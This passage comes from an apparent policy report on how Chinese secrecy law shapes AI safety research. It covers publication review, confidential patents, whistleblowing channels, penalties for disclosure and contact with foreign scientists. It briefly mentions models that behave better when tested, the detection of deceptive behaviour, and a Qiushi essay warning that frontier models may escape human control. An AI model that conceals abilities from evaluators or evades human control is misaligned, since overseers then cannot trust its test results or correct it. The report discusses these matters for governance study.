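Talks are harder to control. The 2015 rules forbid state secrets in open lectures, study visits and joint research, and in private conversation and correspondence. A reviewer can check a speaker's slides in advance but not her answers to questions. Someone who worked on a classified project might sensibly refuse to answer even harmless questions about her results, since refusing only the sensitive ones could itself reveal something.

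An ordinary patent requires the inventor to publish how the invention works, which conflicts with secrecy rules. The 2015 rules bar patents of any kind on top-secret technology. For technology at the two lower levels of secrecy, the inventor can apply for a confidential patent, which the patent office does not publish. The body that classified the technology must agree. An ordinary patent is possible only after declassification. If a researcher on a secret project invented a better way to detect deceptive behaviour in models, a confidential patent would protect her employer's rights without revealing the method to other laboratories.

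### Four kinds of output from a classified project

Once a project is classified, the reviewer mainly checks whether a publication involves the project's secret points. Under the 2015 rules, secret points in science and technology usually include the aims, technical route and process of a classified project, data in sensitive fields, key know-how and parameters, and classified uses of a result.

The table applies this list to four things a safety team might want to release. The outcomes are inferences from the rules, because there is no public record of how reviewers have treated such material from a classified AI project.

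| Output | Likely outcome | What a reviewer would probably remove |
|---|---|---|
| General method | Could pass | The project's aims, and tests or settings designed for it |
| Test result on a named model | Could pass with details removed if the model is public; otherwise could not | The client, the planned use and scores on the client's tasks |
| Incident report | Could pass only as a general warning | The user, the setting, the damage and the safeguard that failed |
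| Model weights | Could not pass | Nothing useful would remain |

A general method has the best chance of being published. A technique for checking whether a model recognises that it is being tested can apply to any model, and the rules forbid classifying it if it is already public. A new technique has less protection from classification, because the "technical route" of a classified project may be one of its secret points. The safest approach would be to repeat the work on a publicly available model, outside the project and on separate computers, and publish only that version. The project's managers would still have to agree that the method itself reveals nothing secret.

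Whether a test result on a named model can be published depends heavily on whether people outside the project have the model. If anyone can download it, a general score reveals little, and the rule against classifying what an organisation can't keep within a limited circle favours release. But a paper from a team known to work for the police could reveal that the police use the model. If a model exists only inside the project, even its name might be secret. Readers might then learn only that "a large language model" failed a test, which would not help them decide whether to trust any particular system.

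An incident report explains what went wrong in real use, which may be what other developers most need to know. It also contains several items on the list of secret points, including the use itself. China's rules for AI incidents mainly call for reporting to the authorities. Zhang Linghan, a professor who helps shape Chinese AI policy, said that regulation of frontier AI does not require regular adversarial testing and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance published the interview, and *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, summarised it. A key standards body has also released guidelines for AI emergencies, but they mention frontier risks only briefly, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

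The state could still publish an incident quickly. Under Article 20 of the State Secrets Law, when an organisation decides that its work requires it to publish something it had kept secret while handling a matter, formal publication counts as declassification. A ministry could therefore publish a warning to hospitals about a dangerous fault before the secrecy term ended. The ministry would decide whether to do so, and the researcher who found the fault could only recommend publication.

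Model weights are the clearest case, because nobody can remove the secret parts and release the rest. Under the 2015 rules, even transferring a classified result to another organisation in China requires a secrecy agreement and approval from the body that classified it. A public release would make the weights permanently available to everyone. Organisations must declassify a secret early if it has already spread beyond recovery, but that provision covers accidental disclosure and does not permit deliberate release.

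Model weights face other controls even when they are not secret. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 officials discussed export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. They also considered making leaks of proprietary model technology an offence under the National Security Law. The controls proposed in October were milder, and Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases. Officials may still introduce "tiered governance" of open models, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. If the top tier stayed closed, outside safety researchers would lose direct access to the models that most need testing, even if those models were not classified as secret.

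### A version of the hypothetical finding that might pass

Suppose the hypothetical researcher's contract is classified. She drafts a paper on her finding, including the model's name, its scores on the client's tasks and the prompts that exposed the problem. Her company must review the draft before she submits it, and if her post is classified, she also has her own duty to seek review. This draft would almost certainly fail the review.

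She could write a second version using only public models. It would cite the published Fudan study, describe a better way to measure the effect and report results that anyone could reproduce. This version has a reasonable chance of publication, especially if the contract marks its secret points narrowly. It would be scientifically useful, but it would leave out the most urgent fact, that the fault exists in a model that a state body plans to use.

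The omission could also mislead readers, who might reasonably assume that the company had checked its own model and found nothing worth reporting. She could not correct them, because saying that she had left out a model would invite questions about which one. Her employer can also make her miss a conference deadline by taking its time.

If the contract is unclassified and the client treats the scores only as work secrets, she has more room to negotiate. For example, she might offer to delay publication until the company has fixed the model, and the client could agree without consulting the secrecy authorities.

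### Coronavirus research in 2020

The coronavirus outbreak shows how publication approval in China can work when a scientific subject suddenly becomes politically sensitive. The magazine Caixin later reported that the National Health Commission had ordered laboratories on 3 January 2020 not to publish information about the new disease without permission, and to hand over or destroy their samples. The Associated Press found that the authorities withheld the virus's genome for more than a week after three government laboratories had decoded it.

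Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, and his colleagues published the first SARS-CoV-2 genome on 11 January 2020 through an Australian collaborator. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Government institutions then released their own sequences.

Formal controls on papers followed. In December 2020 the Associated Press described leaked documents from that spring. A notice of 2 March from a task force under the State Council required central coordination of coronavirus publications and warned that people whose unauthorized publications caused serious harm to society would be held to account. Another notice told staff at China's disease control agency not to share data or samples with outsiders.

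CNN reported in April 2020 that two universities had briefly posted online a directive from the Education Ministry's science and technology department. Under the directive, a paper on the origin of the coronavirus had to go from the university's academic committee to the ministry and then to the State Council task force, and researchers could submit it to a journal only after the task force had replied. The university's committee could approve other coronavirus papers itself, but it had to consider whether the timing was right as well as their academic value.

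Much useful research still appeared. *The Lancet* published a description of the first hospital patients on 24 January, three weeks after the commission's order. In May, under the stricter rules, it published the first human trial of a vaccine from the Chinese company CanSino. Research on the origin of the virus took longer to appear. Staff from the disease control agency began taking samples at the Huanan market in Wuhan in January 2020, but did not release their full analysis as a preprint until February 2022. *Nature* published it in April 2023. No public document proves that the approval rules caused this delay, although the subject clearly fell under the stricter route.

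These controls required approval for all papers on a subject, whether or not anyone had formally classified them, and more politically sensitive subjects needed approval from higher officials. A similar order for AI would probably let most technical safety papers through and send a few subjects to top officials, such as a serious accident or a fault in a government system. This is an inference from a public health emergency in which foreign governments were blaming China, and officials might treat AI differently. But the 2020 orders show that they can set up such a system within weeks and without a new law.

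Zhang's case also shows the risk of relying on individuals to disclose findings. His team's decision to release the genome helped laboratories abroad start work on tests and vaccines, but he had no assurance that the authorities would tolerate it. Another laboratory with a patient sample could have sequenced the genome itself, whereas outsiders would find it much harder to rediscover a fault in a classified model.

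### Careers without publications

Since most of the main Chinese safety groups are at universities, papers affect their members' promotion, grants and reputation. The Science and Technology Progress Law, which China's legislature revised in December 2021, offers general protection but has no provision for researchers who cannot publish for secrecy reasons. The closest provisions are these:

- Article 57 forbids unfair treatment of scientific staff and their results.
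- Article 63 calls for different standards of evaluation for different kinds of scientific work.
- Article 109 provides for disciplinary sanctions against people who abuse their power to suppress research or persecute researchers.

A researcher could cite Article 63 to argue that her university should judge secret work by something other than published papers. Article 109 would help her only if she could show abuse of power, which a manager following secrecy rules could easily deny. She could not use the law to claim a general right to publish, because Article 106 of the same law requires the state to protect scientific secrets.

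Article 38 of the 2015 rules covers awards, commendations and professional titles for people who helped develop state scientific secrets. An organisation may not count it against them that a result is unsuitable for publication. If secrecy keeps a paper out of open journals, the organisation must judge the paper's actual quality objectively and fairly.

This rule offers real protection inside the Chinese system, but it names no procedure for the assessment and no penalty for ignoring it. A fair assessment also needs reviewers who understand the subject and have permission to read the paper, and a field this small may have very few of them. Article 38 applies only to state secrets, so it does not help someone whose employer withholds a result as a trade secret or a work secret.

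Research kept secret can't affect people outside the system. A foreign university will not give much weight to papers it can't read, and other scientists can't cite them. Someone else may publish the same finding first and get the credit. If the secrecy term is ten years, a doctoral student who made a discovery could be well into her career before anyone outside the project knew about her work.

Working independently is difficult. EconoTimes cites an essay by Nick Corvino, who argues that limited philanthropy and a shortage of full-time posts restrict independent safety researchers in China, and describes their funding as "basically no money". Foreign nonprofits can support work in China only through a registered office or a Chinese partner. A young researcher who wants to avoid classified work must therefore choose mostly among universities, state laboratories and companies, all of which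 might take on such work.

Some good researchers would probably avoid safety work on the most capable models and study public ones instead. Others might accept the secrecy in return for better pay, more computing power and access to models nobody else can test. It is unclear from the rules alone which effect would be larger.

### Dangerous findings and ordinary corporate silence

Some safety findings should not be published in full. A paper that explained exactly how to make a model help with a biological weapon could do more harm than the fault it reported. Computer security researchers have long handled a milder form of this problem by telling the developer first, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing, often without the details an attacker would need. A secrecy review could similarly remove dangerous instructions from a paper while keeping its warning about the fault.

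Chinese secrecy law requires a reviewer to ask whether publication would harm national security and interests, which under the 2015 rules include the country's reputation and competitiveness. A reviewer could therefore block a finding that is safe to publish because it would embarrass a ministry, but would not stop one that is dangerous to the public if it involves no state secret. Laboratories would do better to have people who understand the risk review dangerous details separately, whatever the secrecy rules require.

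Companies outside China also withhold results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier laboratories are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. According to a summary by Fudan University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts or the size of their datasets. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 were released without their training code. The low rate of disclosure that SemiAnalysis found among Chinese companies is therefore weak evidence of secrecy law's effect, since commercial caution or a lack of testing could also explain it.

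Classification would still make it harder to get a withheld result released. Enough pressure from customers, journalists or regulators can lead a company to reverse its decision to withhold a result, but if the contract is classified, the company also needs the agreement of the body that classified the work. Classification would also prevent independent testing. A university can test a public model when the company stays silent about it, as Fudan did, but outsiders cannot test a secret model, and an insider who publishes the result without permission risks prison.

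## Raising concerns inside and outside a classified project

A researcher barred from publishing a finding can still try to get someone to act on it by telling a superior, writing to a higher authority, reporting to a regulator or going to the public. Chinese law generally permits a warning that stays among people approved to know the secret, but she can be punished for one that goes beyond them, even if it is accurate and well meant.

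### Telling a superior

Telling a superior is the safest option, since the State Secrets Law does not stop colleagues on a project from discussing its faults. But Article 21 requires organisations to limit knowledge of a secret to named individuals where possible, so even the company's head of safety may not be among them. The researcher would then need approval before briefing him. She should also write her report on the project's system, because Article 29 forbids sending secrets over the internet or telephone networks without the required protection.

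Secrecy law does not require a researcher to report a fault, but other rules impose similar duties. Under China's 2023 trial measures on ethics review, researchers must promptly inform their ethics committee if changes in a project may alter its ethical risks. The Work Safety Law requires employees to report accident hazards immediately and forbids employers to cut their pay or dismiss them for raising safety problems. That law deals mainly with workplaces such as factories, mines and building sites, so it would apply much more clearly to a model that controls machinery than to one that sorts emergency calls.

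A researcher's manager may agree that a fault is serious and still do nothing, because reporting it could lose the company the contract. The researcher then has to decide whether to report it to someone more senior.

### Writing to a higher authority

Article 41 of China's constitution lets citizens criticise state bodies, make suggestions to them and report officials who break the law or neglect their duties. Article 82 of the National Security Law of 2015 repeats these rights for national security work. A researcher who finds a fault in a model built for the police could therefore present it as a security problem and write to the ministry above the client.

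Article 254 of the Criminal Law punishes state officials who abuse their power to retaliate against people who complain or report wrongdoing. Serious cases carry up to seven years in prison. The article does not cover managers at private companies, who are the most likely to dismiss a researcher who raises concerns.

The right to complain does not include a right to disclose secrets in the complaint. Article 28 of the State Secrets Law forbids sending classified documents by ordinary post or courier. Under the 2025 classification rules, an organisation outside the approved group may learn a secret only with the consent of the body that classified it. A researcher who sends her test scores to a ministry that has no part in the project could therefore break the law unless she has consent from the body whose project she is criticising.

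The body above the one that classified the material is a better choice, because the law lets superior bodies change or lift a classification, and they can hardly do that without seeing the material. She would still have to use a secure channel. It would be even safer to write that there is a serious fault, without giving details, and ask to meet someone who has access, but an official could easily ignore such a letter.

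### Reporting to a regulator

No Chinese whistleblower law specific to AI appears to be in force. Several general rules let people report problems, but each covers only part of what a safety researcher might find:

- **Generative AI services.** The interim measures of 2023 let users report services that break the rules. They apply to services offered to the public in China, so they would not cover a model that exists only inside a state project.
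- **Cybersecurity.** Anyone may report acts that endanger network security, and the authorities must keep the person's identity confidential. Rules from 2021 also require companies to report security vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a model would probably count. A tendency to behave better under test probably would not.
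- **Consumer and product safety.** The market regulator has paid rewards of up to one million yuan since 2021 for reports of serious violations, mainly in areas such as food, medicines and industrial equipment.

Chinese policy does recognise internal whistleblowing. In 2019 the State Council called for a system of "whistle-blowers" (吹哨人), with large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major hidden dangers. Regulators could extend this to AI without changing the principle, but they would still need to let someone on a classified project speak to an official who is not on its access list, which none of the rules above allows.

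### Reporting leaks and reporting dangers

The duty to report a leak is much stricter than any duty to report a dangerous model. Article 47 of the State Secrets Law requires anyone who finds that a secret has leaked, or may leak, to take immediate steps to limit the damage and promptly tell the organisation concerned. The implementing regulation gives that organisation 24 hours to inform the secrecy authorities. Each local authority then has 24 hours to pass the report up, until it reaches the National Administration. A company with a secrecy qualification can lose it for reporting late.

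The state also pays for such reports. CISTEC's *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足（その 2）* (2023) describes June 2022 measures that reward citizens for reporting acts that endanger national security. The rewards range from under 10,000 yuan to more than 100,000. The paper also describes a website where the Ministry of State Security asks for reports.

The nearest equivalent for dangers is the Emergency Response Law, which China revised in 2024. It requires anyone who learns of an emergency to tell the local government or another responsible body immediately. The national emergency plan of February 2025 added AI security to the risks it covers, so a serious AI accident could well count. But the law defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm, which hardly fits a bad test result on a model nobody has used yet.

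If the hypothetical researcher found her test report on an unprotected server, she would have to act at once, and her company would have to notify the authorities within a day. But no rule would clearly require her to tell anyone outside the company if she found that the model concealed a dangerous ability.

### Telling the public

Neither the State Secrets Law nor the offences in the Criminal Law contain a public-interest defence. A court does not have to consider whether the information was important to the public, whether officials had ignored earlier warnings or whether the disclosure prevented harm. It could take the defendant's motives into account in sentencing.

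The closest general defence is necessity, in Article 21 of the Criminal Law. It protects a person who causes damage because she has no other way to save the public, or anyone else, from a danger that is already happening. If a model were about to shut down a hospital's equipment and nobody with authority responded, a lawyer could at least argue necessity. A test result that points to future harm would probably not count as a present danger. No court is publicly known to have accepted this defence for disclosing a state secret.

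The penalty also depends on whom she tells. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2001 interpretation, posting a secret on the internet counts as the domestic leaking offence if the circumstances are serious. Penalties are heavier when the recipient is foreign, so an email to a foreign journalist could bring a longer prison sentence than a public post that the same journalist might read. A public post is still likely to lead to prosecution, because under guidelines that prosecutors issued in 2006, deliberately spreading a state secret to the public is enough to open a case.

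### Lawful ways to contest secrecy

Instead of disclosing a secret, a researcher could argue that the information should not be classified. The law has several provisions on wrongful secrecy, but most are for organisations or officials to use.

| Provision | Who can use it | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute over status (State Secrets Law, Art. 25) | Organisations | A decision by the national or provincial secrecy authority | An individual needs her employer to act |
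| Correction of wrongful classification (State Secrets Law, Art. 50) | Secrecy authorities | A notice telling the organisation to correct it | No formal application by individuals |
| Ban on classifying what the law requires to be public (implementing regulation, Art. 5) | Anyone can cite it to the classifying body | A legal ground for declassification | No procedure of its own |
| Complaint about state security organs (Counter-espionage Law, Art. 52) | Any individual or organisation | An investigation and a reply | Covers only misconduct by those organs |

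A researcher whose work has been wrongly classified may be able to trigger a correction herself. Article 61 of the implementing regulation requires the secrecy authorities to accept citizens' reports of suspected secrecy violations and to protect the lawful rights of those who make them. Wrongful classification breaks secrecy law, so a report about it fits the wording, although the provision was probably written with leaks in mind, since the rest of the article concerns them. The authorities could then use Article 50 to tell the organisation to correct its decision. This is an inference from the text, and there is no known example of a researcher doing it. Neither article requires the authorities to tell her the outcome.

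An employer willing to help can use Article 22 of the implementing regulation, which lets an organisation suggest to the original classifier, or to its superior, that a secret no longer needs protection. A company that wants to keep its client might well prefer this gentler option to a formal dispute.

The ban on classification in Article 5 applies only when another law requires disclosure. China's open-government rules, for example, tell government bodies to publish emergency warnings and the results of product-quality inspections, but they exempt state secrets. An official could argue that this exemption allows the information to be withheld, and the researcher could reply that Article 5 forbids classifying it in the first place. The official's reading would leave Article 5 with almost no practical effect. The 2025 rules help the researcher a little, because they require organisations to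 declassify a secret early if the law now requires its publication or it needs to be widely known to the public. However, they do not forbid officials from classifying information because it would reveal a mistake or embarrass them.

Article 52 of the Counter-espionage Law is the most generous to individuals. Anyone may complain to a higher state security organ, the supervision authorities or prosecutors that state security officers have exceeded or abused their powers. The body that accepts the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the person the result. The researcher could use Article 52 if officers seized her laptop without the required approval, but she could not use it to challenge a ministry's decision to classify her report.

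Article 52 of the law forbids retaliation against people who help the state security organs and people who complain about them. But the penalties in Article 60, which include up to ten days' detention, apply only to retaliation against those who helped. A complainant would have to rely on more general laws.

### Lawyers and trials

A researcher who wants legal advice before raising a concern cannot simply show a lawyer her classified report, because the lawyer is not approved to know its contents. She could describe the problem in general terms, but much of the advice would depend on the details.

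The Criminal Procedure Law requires closed hearings for cases that involve state secrets, although the court must still announce the verdict publicly. If the authorities prosecuted her, she could not use the trial to tell the public about the fault, and her lawyer could go to prison for revealing protected information from it.

The Criminal Law lists supplying secrets abroad as a crime against national security. If a researcher were under investigation for it, her lawyer would need the investigators' permission to see her in custody. Investigators could also hold her for up to six months at a place they choose, outside the ordinary detention system. Neither rule applies to the domestic leaking offence, which is in a different chapter of the law. But if she counts as a public official, as the head of a university laboratory might, a supervision commission could investigate her for that offence,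 and people in its custody have no access to a lawyer.

The law lets defendants choose their own lawyers, but in politically sensitive cases families have repeatedly said that the authorities pressed them to accept lawyers picked by officials.

### Staff who report on classified work in the United States

American law also punishes people who give classified documents to the press, and courts do not let them argue that the public benefited. In 2021 a judge sentenced Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for leaking documents about drone strikes. Staff who report through official channels have more protection than in China. Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" involving classified information to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees of Congress. The concern must relate to intelligence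 activities, so the law would cover only some AI faults. Later rules forbid agencies to retaliate, including by revoking security clearances. These protections depend heavily on inspectors general being independent, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. Executive Order 13526 (2009) forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and lets anyone authorised to hold the information challenge its classification.

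### Two doctors who went outside official channels

The two best-known medical cases partly support the common claim that Chinese authorities punish anyone who gives the public bad news, but the authorities did not rely on secrecy law in either case.

Jiang Yanyong was a retired surgeon at a leading military hospital in Beijing. In early April 2003 the health minister announced that the city had 12 cases of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease. Jiang knew from colleagues that one military hospital alone had about 60 patients. He wrote to two television stations, including the state broadcaster, but neither used his letter. *Time* magazine then published his account. Within two weeks the leadership had dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and officials had raised the city's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339.

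The authorities could probably have accused Jiang of leaking a state secret. *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (Huang, 2004) explains that under 1996 rules, infectious disease outbreaks were state secrets until the health ministry announced them. The authorities did not prosecute Jiang, and Chinese media praised him for a time. In June 2004 the military detained him for about seven weeks, after he wrote to national leaders asking them to reconsider their judgment of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Officials said he had broken military discipline.

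On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told a private chat group of former classmates that seven patients from a local market had SARS. He soon corrected himself, saying it was a coronavirus whose type was still being determined, but screenshots had already spread. On 3 January 2020 the police made him sign a letter of admonition for making false statements that disturbed public order. The letter cited the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which deals with minor offences. Li died of the new disease on 7 February. After an investigation by the National Supervisory Commission, the police withdrew the letter in March, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers.

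Both doctors were broadly right, and the state eventually admitted it, but only because the disease spread until nobody could deny it. If a researcher revealed a fault in a classified model, officials could deny it for years, and the case against her would be stronger because the project was formally secret.

Courts use secrecy law against people who disclose politically sensitive documents. In 2005 a court in Changsha sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for illegally providing state secrets abroad. He had emailed a website in New York his notes on an official instruction to the media about the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen protests. The secrecy authorities had certified the instruction as top secret.

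### The letter behind the 863 programme

Others argue that Chinese leaders listen to scientists who approach them privately. Their best example is from March 1986, when Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun wrote to the central leadership. The four had worked on China's nuclear, satellite or optics programmes. They warned that China would fall behind unless it followed the advanced technologies the United States and Europe were developing, including those in the American missile-defence programme.

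The letter reached Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, through his son-in-law. Two days after the letter was dated, Deng wrote on it that officials should discuss it with experts and decide quickly. In November, after months of consultation, the leadership approved a research programme with planned funding of 10 billion yuan. The programme was named 863 after the year and month of the letter.

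Officials responded because Deng had instructed them to in writing, not because the scientists had a legal right to an answer. The scientists had also asked for more money for technology to compete with foreign powers, which leaders could easily welcome, and had not accused anyone of hiding a fault. Jiang's 2004 letter also appealed to the leadership, but its text soon became public, and it led to his detention. A letter's subject and its author's standing seem to matter more than whether the author sends it privately.

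The hypothetical researcher's warning would fall somewhere between these letters. It is technical, and the police have an interest in knowing that their model is unreliable, but it would also show that someone had approved a faulty system. She would do better to persuade a senior scientist with the right access to raise it for her. A few Chinese AI scientists have that standing. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, wrote to Xi Jinping in 2024 and received a public reply, although the exchange was about his teaching.

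### Risks that people in China discuss openly

General warnings about AI are now clearly acceptable. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could threaten human survival. It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. As an example of the harm that poor disclosure can do, it says that conflicting national rules on reporting vulnerabilities delayed the response to faults in widely used open models in 2026.

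The journal's website repeated the passage on human survival on 27 November, so it was hardly an editorial slip. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The essay names no Chinese laboratory and does not discuss what an employee who finds such signs should do.

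Chinese scientists had said similar things before. In 2023 the AI researcher Zeng Yi wrote in *AI会灭绝人类?* (曾, 陈 and 李), a discussion for the news site Huanqiu, that most people have a right to know about AI's potential risks. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* of an irreversible loss of human control. Their co-authors included Yao and two other Tsinghua professors, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, and a Tsinghua website published a Chinese translation.

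State media are more willing to give foreign examples. In a July 2026 overview of AI risks, Xinhua quoted Geoffrey Hinton's warning that people must make sure AI does not turn on them, and described the fears that Anthropic's Mythos model had caused. It mentioned DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen only as cheap, open models that help developing countries. Researchers at places such as Concordia AI and Fudan can go further, at least about models that outsiders can test.

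Calls to slow AI development are less welcome. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". Xi Jinping had nevertheless said during his visit to Washington that AI must stay under human control. The ministry was responding to an American company, so its reaction does not show that a Chinese scientist would get into trouble for proposing the same thing.

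Employees of Chinese laboratories do speak publicly about where AI is heading. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote a widely read post in September 2026, which *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates in part. He expected AI to match his own programming work within a year and described companies as caught in a cruel arms race. He broke off a passage about a future communist society because he worried it would not pass the censors. His post criticised Anthropic and OpenAI by name but did not accuse his own employer of hiding a danger.

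That kind of accusation seems to be missing in China. In the same month, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, published a long warning after he resigned, and 陈's Huxiu article *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？* (2026) asked why China had stayed so quiet while Americans argued about it. Secrecy law is only one possible reason. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that many Chinese people find predictions of an AI catastrophe remote and expect the state to be able to switch off a dangerous system. Chinese laboratories also employ far fewer safety staff who could resign in protest.

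The hypothetical researcher could therefore quote *Qiushi* in a public talk and say that frontier models may be escaping human control. But if her contract is classified, she could not add that she had seen signs of this in the model she tests for the police.

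## Keeping contact with foreign colleagues

A researcher can exchange information with scientists abroad either through personal contact, which she arranges herself, or through authorised contact, which an organisation arranges with state approval. Personal contact includes messages, joint papers and visits, while authorised contact includes official delegations, dialogues and joint testing of AI models. Chinese law generally permits personal contact that involves no protected information, but it allows state secrets to be shared with foreigners only through authorised contact. If the state classified more AI work, a researcher could discuss less of it through personal contact.

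### Rules on personal contact

Article 29 of the State Secrets Law forbids any mention of state secrets in private dealings and communications. NPC Observer's chart shows that the wording of this ban has not changed since 2010. Unlike the article's rule on networks, the ban has no exception for protected channels, so using an encrypted messaging app would not make a disclosure lawful. Article 28 also forbids anyone to mail or ship secret documents out of the country.

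Neither article stops a researcher from writing to a foreigner about open work. However, the 2015 science and technology secrecy rules require classified staff to tell their employer's secrecy office before they take part in scientific exchanges with foreigners, whatever the subject. The rules do not specify whether an exchange includes correspondence. A video call about a published paper might count, and a cautious employee would report it.

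The ban on secrets in open joint research still allows joint papers. A researcher on a classified project could write one with a foreign co-author about a publicly available model, if she kept the paper separate from the project and it passed the secrecy review.

Other rules restrict help with technology that is not secret. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* quotes outbound investment rules, in effect since 1 July 2026, that restrict cross-border technical guidance and training connected with prohibited exports. These rules are unlikely to cover a conversation about a safety finding, but they could apply if a Chinese company trained a foreign partner's staff to use a controlled method. The trade secret rules that took effect a month earlier also extend protection beyond China's borders, according to Digital Watch's *China tightens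 controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws* (2026). A company could therefore object if a foreign laboratory used test data that one of the company's employees had sent without permission.

### How an organisation can share secrets with foreigners

Article 37 of the 2024 law covers organisations that give state secrets to foreign parties or to bodies that foreigners have set up in China. It also covers foreign employees who need secrets for their work. The 2010 law named the departments that had to approve these disclosures, while the 2024 law refers only to "relevant state regulations". The 2015 rules still appear to set the procedure for scientific secrets.

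| Level of the scientific secret | Who must approve giving it to a foreign party |
|---|---|
| Top secret | Generally not allowed; if truly necessary, the responsible central department must agree and the science ministry must then approve |
| Highly secret | The responsible central department |
| Secret | The responsible central department or its provincial counterpart |

The implementing regulation also requires the organisation to assess the disclosure, sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient and make sure the recipient complies. An individual researcher cannot use this procedure herself and would have to persuade her employer to apply. The foreign scientist who received the result would probably be unable to publish it.

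Information from abroad can also become a state secret. Article 13 lists, among possible state secrets, matters that China has promised a foreign party to keep secret. If a British institute gave a Chinese laboratory a confidential set of test questions, officials could classify the questions in China. The institute's staff might then be free to discuss the test while researchers at the Chinese laboratory were not.

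Article 38 requires the host of a meeting that involves state secrets to take precautions and instruct the participants. The implementing regulation requires the host to set the meeting's secrecy level, limit and identify the participants, and use a suitable venue and equipment. Online meetings must also comply with state secrecy standards. These duties do not apply to an open workshop, but its participants may not discuss secrets. A foreign scientist could join a classified session only if the organisation had first obtained approval to share the secrets with her.

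### Official warnings to academics

The Ministry of State Security opened a public WeChat account in August 2023 and has used it to warn about foreign contacts. In September 2024 the ministry told students with access to sensitive research that foreign spies might pose as university scholars, research fellows or consultants, and that they might offer well-paid part-time work or start a romance to get information.

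In October 2023 state television described the case of Hou, a defence institute employee who went to an American university as a visiting scholar in 2013. According to the broadcast, American intelligence recruited him there and he passed on state secrets. Academics learn from such cases that an ordinary visit can lead to an espionage case, although the authorities accused Hou of far more than academic conversation.

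Officials are also concerned about fake invitations. In June 2022 Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does defence research, reported that hackers had sent its staff and students malware in emails about research reviews, thesis defences and travel abroad. The university and the local police issued that warning, and it is unclear whether the ministry has given specific advice on peer review for foreign journals. A reviewer who comments only on the submitted paper reveals little, but she could give away a secret by saying that her own project had found the opposite result.

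Under rules the ministry issued in 2021, key organisations must brief staff on espionage before they travel abroad and interview them when they return. A researcher who expects questions after every trip may decide that a short workshop is not worth attending, even though Chinese officials have repeatedly said that the Counter-espionage Law does not target normal exchanges.

### Dialogues between scientists

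Senior Chinese scientists still meet foreign colleagues, both in China and abroad, to discuss AI safety. The best-known series of meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua founded in 2023 with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group has met five times: in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

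Yao and Zhang both travelled to the three-day London meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (3 June 2026). The participants warned in their statement that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities. They called on governments to cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and asked for stronger safeguards and better testing.

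The meeting took place around the time Bloomberg reported the wider travel controls on AI staff, so those controls had not ended senior academic travel. But Yao and Zhang are among the best-known computer scientists in China, and their university publicised the trip. A junior employee who tests unreleased models at a company might well find it harder to get approval to travel. The statement also concerned threats from third parties, which scientists can discuss without revealing faults in their own country's systems.

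Contact with Europe continues too. *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes four meetings of Chinese and European experts that the center held with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, in 2024 and 2025. "Track II" means unofficial talks between experts, who often brief their governments. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the opening ceremony of AIR Net (2025), a research network on AI development and governance. An undated account by Tsinghua University describes Chinese and American scholars discussing catastrophic AI risks at a meeting with the American senator Bernie Sanders.

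Chinese experts also helped write the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, Zeng sat on the international advisory panel, Yao and Zhang Yaqin were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. According to China Daily, the 2026 edition describes China's AI safety governance framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies. This contact requires little travel and relies on published material, so it could probably survive a classified programme, though the Chinese contributors would have less to report about the most capable Chinese models.

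Foreign scientists would lose a good deal if they had less contact with Chinese colleagues. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States.

### Government talks in 2026

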